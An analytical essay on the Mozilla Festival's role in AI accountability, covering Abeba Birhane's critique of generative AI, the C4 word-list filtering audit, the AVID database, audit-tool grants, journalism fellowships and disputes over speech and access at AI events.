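Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a similar high-level description of their datasets. These documents can help auditors decide where to look and regulators check what companies disclose. But the kind of audit Birhane does, which can include counting hateful captions, requires access to the data itself, so it still can't be done on the most closely guarded datasets.

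### The 2025 keynote

Birhane's MozFest keynote was the full version of a talk that United Nations officials had made her cut that July. As she described it in an interview with Computer Says Maybe, the talk began with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover problems such as hunger and gender discrimination. Progress has stalled on some goals and reversed on others. Birhane argued that these problems have deep historical and political causes, so solving them requires political will before technology.

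She then argued that generative AI worsens inequality at each stage of its production. Developers collect data that represent some people much better than others, and their cleaning methods remove more of what marginalised groups write. Companies pay data labellers very little for distressing work, and data centres consume large amounts of energy and water. She compared using such systems for social good to trying to build a palace from rotting wood.

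Birhane's slides for the July version of the talk, *AI for Social Good* (2025), cite a finding that 12 elite institutions and companies produced over half of the datasets used to measure performance across more than 26,000 research papers. They also cite evidence of hidden prejudice in language models against speakers of some dialects. Digital Watch's summary of the talk, *AI for social good* (2025), adds that Birhane used algorithms for allocating welfare as a main example of harm to marginalised people.

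The dataset audit that most clearly featured in Birhane's festival talk is a 2021 study of C4, a text dataset made by Google. She did not co-write the study, but she used it in describing the talk. The July slides also include her earlier audit of LAION-400M, which found misogyny, pornography and racist stereotypes, so the MozFest audience probably heard about that too. The slides do not mention the hate-scaling study, which Mozilla publicised in a press release in July 2023, more than three months after Birhane's festival session on auditing standards.

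### The word list behind C4

C4 contains 365 million English documents from an April 2019 copy of the web. To remove offensive language, Google deleted every page containing a word on a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". The list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the dataset without the list and examined the roughly 30 million documents it had removed, which held a fifth of the text. In a sample of 100,000 of these documents, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

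The list also removed some dialects far more than others:

| Most likely dialect of the document | Share removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The researchers did not know who had written the pages. They used a model that had learned dialects from 60 million tweets and US census data, and it may be less accurate on web pages. Black speakers use some of the listed words among themselves without offence, which is a problem with the list. It is also a problem with the measurement, because a page could count as African American English partly on the basis of the word that got it deleted.

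Birhane is right that this cleaning method discriminated. The audit also supports her broader claim that the problem arises at more than one stage. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4 was in African American English. If the word list removed 42% of such documents, they made up only about 0.11% before that step, so dropping the list would help only a little. Unless the dialect model missed many pages, most of the shortage arose earlier, through who publishes on the web, what the crawler collected and what other filters removed.

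### Objections to the keynote

Developers can reply that a bad filter is a reason to build a better one. Dodge and colleagues advised against word lists and released a version of C4 without one, so the flaw Birhane described had a partial remedy four years before her talk. Image datasets have improved as well. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, excludes any image that at least one of three classifiers flags as unsafe. It also includes estimates of the gender, age and skin tone of the people shown, which make it easier to audit.

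Better filtering has limits, though. *DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing ways to filter image data, reports that its best models labelled faces as non-human at most 0.1% of the time. But the LAION models in Birhane's follow-up also almost never chose the animal labels; their problem was the label "criminal". DataComp's filtered models also mistook 20.7% of Black men for women in one set of photographs. A strict rule like MONET's could repeat C4's mistake if the classifiers are biased. Birhane and her colleagues cite research showing that hate-speech detectors are more likely to flag tweets in African American English, and warn that filters can erase marginalised languages. Their own hate study relies on a similar detector, so the study's failure count would be a poor guide to what to delete.

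A second objection is that "AI" covers systems trained on very different data. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been useful enough to biologists that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, not from captions scraped off shopping sites, so Birhane's evidence about web data has little bearing on it. Her argument is strongest against general-purpose generative AI and weaker against every use of AI for social good.

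The need for political will doesn't make technology useless, either. A government that wants to prevent a famine can use a crop forecast, even though the forecast cannot make it distribute food. Slow progress on the UN's goals doesn't show that AI is making things worse, because war, debt and the pandemic also held them back.

In her July slides, Birhane asks organisers to judge AI projects by their effects on society instead of by engineering results or summit attendance. By this standard, a more accurate forecast would not count as social good until fewer people went hungry. The test is demanding but fair for projects labelled "AI for good", and people running useful projects could use it to prove her wrong.

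## How the festival connects fellows with other accountability groups

Speaking at the same festival is weak evidence of a network, since the speakers may never work together. Better evidence includes joint work that continues after the event, funding from one group to another, and people who take up roles in both. By this standard, MozFest's strongest links are with volunteers and journalists. MozFest's role in connecting Mozilla's own fellows to other groups is harder to establish.

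### From a working group to AVID

In 2020, MozFest set up working groups on trustworthy AI so people could keep collaborating online between festivals. Engineers and other "AI builders" joined one stream, and artists, journalists, researchers and activists joined another. Tara Vassefi, a lawyer in one group, described weekly project meetings. MozillaWiki's *Working Groups* quotes a member who thought the same project would not have existed without MozFest. Mozilla Festival's *Trustworthy AI Working Group Plug and Play* lists 13 projects at the 2022 festival, including an audit of delivery platforms.

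Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a philosopher who works on AI auditing, led one of the 13, Accountability Case Labs. He thought lawyers, designers, data scientists and others who cared about accountability lacked a common language, and he wanted to bring them together to work through real cases. He proposed the project in July 2021. Accountability Case Labs' *Roadmap & Milestones* credits two dozen contributors and describes the group as volunteer-run.

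The group's first workshop, in January 2022, was about Twitter's bias bounty. At MozFest that March, the group examined ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire. Participants studied a Frye motion, which asks a US court to decide whether experts generally accept the method behind a piece of evidence. A judge who finds the method unreliable can keep its results out of a trial, whereas most auditors can only publish their criticism.

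After the festival, the group ran a session on courts and algorithmic harm in June 2022 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. It also planned to work with Mozilla on transparency guidance for AI builders. Blili-Hamelin helped curate the 2022 festival's sessions on power and ethics. A year later, according to Mozilla Festival's *AI Transparency in Practice demystified! Ask us Anything!*, he hosted the launch of Mozilla's research report on AI transparency.

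At MozFest on 20 March 2023, the day of the launch, Blili-Hamelin also presented AVID, the open database of AI vulnerabilities, which had gone live that January. AVID does not appear to have received a Mozilla grant that year. AVID's *2023 in review* lists two funders: the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, which awarded it a grant in May, and Omidyar Network, which paid for research with the institute Data & Society. Mozilla is also not among the ten organisations that AVID's leaders thank. The Brown Institute's *AVID* describes plans for a community-led editorial process and a shared way of classifying AI failures.

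Blili-Hamelin later became an affiliate of Data & Society and a consultant at the audit firm BABL, according to Data & Society's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, he also coordinated AVID's part in a large public exercise where people tried to make AI models misbehave. Ranjit Singh, who ran the RightsCon session with him, had already co-written a Data & Society report. The working group may have helped Blili-Hamelin make these connections, but he could have met the same people at other events.

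Mozilla's fellows had little visible part in any of this. Accountability Case Labs recommended Raji's writing on audits, so its members were her readers rather than her collaborators. Birhane was due to discuss auditing standards on the afternoon of the transparency launch, but the festival scheduled her session at the same time as Blili-Hamelin's.

### Grants for audit tools

The Mozilla Technology Fund gave outside groups a more direct link to a fellow. On 3 March 2023, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced grants of up to $50,000 each for eight open-source projects. Mozilla expected the projects to contribute to OAT, Raji's project on tools for auditors.

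| Project | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Reward Reports | Compare a system's behaviour over time with its designers' assumptions |
| Evaluation Harness | Add multilingual summaries with human ratings to a tool for testing language models |
| AI Risk Checklists | Share lists of risks openly, building on the AI Incident Database |
| CrossOver | Record what online platforms recommend, using devices in volunteers' homes |
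| AI Forensics | Make tools for studying TikTok and YouTube recommendations easier to use |
| Zeno | Let people explore a model's behaviour through a visual interface |
| Countering Tenant Screening | Collect screening reports and the experiences of people refused a home |
| Gigbox | Gather data from people who work through platforms such as Uber |

Third-party auditors often have to collect evidence without relying on the company's cooperation, and half of these projects do so. CrossOver's devices visit a site as an ordinary user would. The team can then compare the site's recommendations with the data the platform gives researchers, which may reveal gaps in that data. The team had tried this in Belgium and planned to add 14 devices across seven French-speaking countries.

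AI Forensics' team had studied recommendation systems for over seven years, but its code was poorly documented and hard for others to use. Raji's interviewees complained that auditors keep building their own tools and then struggle to maintain them, so money to tidy up existing tools is useful.

These grants pass the money test, but the Foundation made them through a separate programme, and they connect the recipients to Mozilla more than to the festival. The contribution to OAT was also only expected when the grants began. A tool or paper that the recipients produced with Raji would be stronger evidence of a working relationship.

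AVID was not among the eight, but it was indirectly connected through the AI Incident Database, which it counts as a collaborator. Mozilla funded the organisation behind that database to write the risk checklists.

By 2025, Mozilla grantees working on trustworthy AI, data stewardship and environmental justice were pitching their projects live at the festival, and the audience voted for a winner. Such a contest can introduce a project to possible partners, although it rewards a good pitch more than a careful audit.

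### Journalists from the Pulitzer Center

The Pulitzer Center, not Mozilla, funds the "AI Accountability Fellows", journalists who each spend ten months investigating how companies and governments build and use AI. The first four cohorts had 35 fellows, who reported in 29 countries, according to the Center's *AI Accountability Network*.

Mozilla and the Center arranged three panels with these journalists for MozFest House Amsterdam in June 2024. On the first, Joanna Kao and Srishti Jaswal spoke about whom data collection harms or leaves out. Kao had reported on AI aids that make mistakes when describing web pages to blind people, and Jaswal had investigated a data-collection app behind the election campaign of India's ruling party. On another, Niamh McIntyre, who had traced how online gig workers helped train Russian surveillance systems, discussed the labour behind AI with Tatiana Dias.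 On the third, Pablo Jiménez Arandia, Karol Ilagan and the Center's data specialist, Federico Acosta Rainis, explained how reporters investigate algorithms.

The Mozilla Foundation did not announce any Mozilla Fellows as speakers on these panels, but its staff worked with the Center on a separate workshop for journalists.

The two organisations kept up the connection. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) announced nine new fellows, who were to meet the previous cohort at MozFest that October. Before the festival, they were due to attend workshops with civil society groups. Each fellow receives up to $25,000 and, for the first time, must plan how the findings will reach affected communities and policymakers. Birhane and Raji's study of audits suggests this requirement is sensible, since journalists' investigations had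 consequences that most academic audits lacked.

This relationship has lasted longer than a single event and gives journalists and campaigners a reason to meet. But the Center trains and pays its own fellows, so they could still do their reporting if MozFest closed, though they would lose a convenient meeting place.

### Fellows at the 2025 and 2026 festivals

The Mozilla Foundation lists 17 fellows for 2025. Several worked on AI accountability, including Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights. The cohort also included Paz Peña, who researches data centres in Latin America, and Buschek.

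Of the fellows' sessions at the festival, Peña's had the clearest connection to accountability. It drew on her research and began with a 15-minute talk, after which participants discussed what a community can do when it learns that an AI data centre is coming. They were to consider what information residents can obtain and how much big technology companies influence which policies governments think are possible.

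Louis Barclay, who ran the parody workshop, also exhibited The Box with Nitya Kuthiala. This was a joke product worn over the face to protect against deepfakes, and it drew attention to fake sexual images of women. The Mozilla Festival session list does not name Kapoor or Pakzad, but they may still have spoken, since the list also omits Birhane's keynote. Mozilla's selection in Mozilla Festival (2025) starts with Ruha Benjamin, the performer Jason Silva, the whistleblower Chelsea Manning and the artist Malik Afegbua, none of whom was a 2025 fellow.

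Other groups presented plenty of accountability work. Lorenzo Porcaro presented European Commission-funded research on how music recommendations narrow what people hear. Brandi Geurkink and four others explained a proposed minimum standard for the data large platforms should make public. Hanna recalls a session led by Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International and a colleague, in which people mapped resistance to border surveillance. Mozilla had gathered people with related interests but mostly in separate sessions, and none of these three listed a 2025 fellow among its speakers.

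It is unclear which 2026 fellows spoke at that year's festival. Its advocacy track would have suited a fellow who audits AI.

People probably make more connections at MozFest than speaker lists show. Belshaw, who attended in 2026, enjoyed the sessions but thought the best experiences were in the corridors. He talked about AI infrastructure with someone from Mozilla.ai, a company Mozilla founded. A fellow might meet a future co-author in the same way, but a resulting joint paper or grant would appear months later and might not mention MozFest.

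### Birhane's keynote in Geneva

Birhane's 2025 keynote is a clearer example of the festival helping an accountability researcher. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that runs the AI for Good summit, had invited her to speak in Geneva that July. The ITU described her as a Mozilla Foundation senior fellow, about two years after her fellowship had ended.

In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, Birhane (2025) recounts that she had sent the organisers an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week before the summit. Two hours before the talk, they told her to change the slides or hold an informal conversation on stage without them. They then went through the slides with her one at a time, and she agreed to most of the cuts, including the removal of every mention of Gaza and Israel.

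Birhane refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. According to her interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that these companies would not stand out. They told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later. Birhane thought they were worried because another speaker had mentioned calling the *New York Times*. She gave the talk with the slide, but the video lacks the first five or six minutes.

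The ITU told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. It did not deny asking for the cuts. Birhane told the outlet that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised.

Birhane blamed the cuts on the summit's closeness to industry. By her count, 37 of its 82 main-stage speakers came from companies, five from universities and three from civil society groups. These figures show whom the organisers favoured, but not why they wanted the cuts. The argument over logos is better evidence for her claim, because she says the organisers objected to her linking the summit's sponsors to genocide. But a UN agency may also have wanted to avoid offending governments, which would explain why it objected to the names of places as well as companies.

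Nabiha Syed, the Mozilla Foundation's executive director, learned of the dispute through Birhane's blog post and invited her to give the full talk at MozFest. Birhane said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that she felt like herself at MozFest and did not have to apologise for her words. The podcast recorded the interview at the festival, in a space Mozilla provided, and its host, Alix Dunn, also took part in Mozilla's grantee contest. This was a friendly setting for discussing Mozilla, though that does not make Birhane's account false.

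At MozFest, Birhane could speak freely, but to people who were more likely to agree with her already. She had accepted the Geneva invitation because a keynote there would reach people who needed to hear her argument. Some of that audience walked out, but others applauded.

### Mozilla's own interests

Mozilla also depends on a large technology company. Google has long supplied most of its income by paying to be the default search engine in Firefox. In her talk, Birhane criticised Google over its contracts with Israel and its filtering of training data. Mozilla thus gave a main-stage slot to a critic of its main funder, which the ITU had been reluctant to do for critics of its own sponsors.

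The invitation probably carried little risk, because Google pays for searches made by Firefox users and a hostile keynote doesn't reduce those searches. A fellow who wanted to present a damaging audit of a product that Mozilla owned or had invested in would test Mozilla's independence more.

There are now more such products. Mark Surman, who then led the Foundation, presented Mozilla.ai at the 2023 festival, on the same day as the sessions on AVID and auditing standards. Mozilla Foundation's *Wrapping up MozFest 2023* describes plans for Mozilla.ai to turn promising ideas into companies or open-source projects. In 2025, the head of Mozilla's investment fund moderated a panel of companies linked to the fund. The festival therefore promotes both businesses in which Mozilla has a stake and people who criticise the industry.

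Mozilla answers that someone has to show that better AI is possible. The Mozilla Foundation describes its products and investments as a way to put trustworthy AI into practice and give people more choice, while it also funds researchers and presses lawmakers for accountability. During the US antitrust case against Google, Mozilla has argued that independent browsers need search payments to survive. Both arguments are reasonable, but in making the second, Mozilla also concedes how much it needs the money. Researchers still can't tell from either argument what would happen to an audit that embarrassed Mozilla.

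One of the 2022 working groups came close to that test when it was developing a trustworthy AI scorecard for Mozilla's own products. Publishing a scorecard with some poor marks would be better evidence of Mozilla's independence than hosting criticism of other companies.

### Who can take part

Julie Brill, the moderator in the 2025 dispute, called Audrey Tang "whatever". Tang suggested "they" and added, "my pronouns are literally 'whatever'". SayIt's transcript, *Unlearning regulation* (2025), records an explanation later in the session that the speakers had discussed pronouns backstage and Brill had repeated Tang's words without that context. Brill and a festival representative both apologised.

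Tang's answer did not resolve the matter for others in the room. Costanza-Chock thanked Brill for the apology but recalled being publicly called "whatever" too. When Costanza-Chock asked about Gaza, Tang pointed to an international petition for "red lines" against uses of AI such as target selection, but thought public awareness was still too low.

Veronyka Gimenes, of the Brazilian group Código Não Binário, did much of the persuading that got the critics a panel the next day. According to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Gimenes described how the group had used hateful comments it received to train a model that detects anti-LGBT abuse in Brazilian Portuguese, a language that previously had no such tool. MozFest's organisers had made a mistake and then let their critics respond on the main stage, whereas the organisers in Geneva had used their control of the stage to limit criticism. Mozilla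 had less at stake, however, because nobody was asking it to do anything that would offend a sponsor.

People who had been refused visas could not press for a panel in this way. Hanna mentions them but gives no number, so it is unclear how many were accountability researchers. Mozilla Festival's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a badge does not cover travel or accommodation and that visitors may need a Schengen visa.

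Visa rules affect the people the festival is supposed to connect. Mozilla lists four of its 17 fellows for 2025 in Kenya, Namibia, Tunisia and Uganda, whose citizens need a visa to enter Spain. So do citizens of five of the nine countries where the Pulitzer Center's new fellows are based: India, Indonesia, Jordan, Kenya and Malawi. An Austrian fellow such as Buschek did not have to apply for a visa, though the others may all have got in.

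The online festivals had no such barrier, and tickets in 2022 were free. Accountability Case Labs began during those years, and its members met and planned their workshops without having to cross a border.
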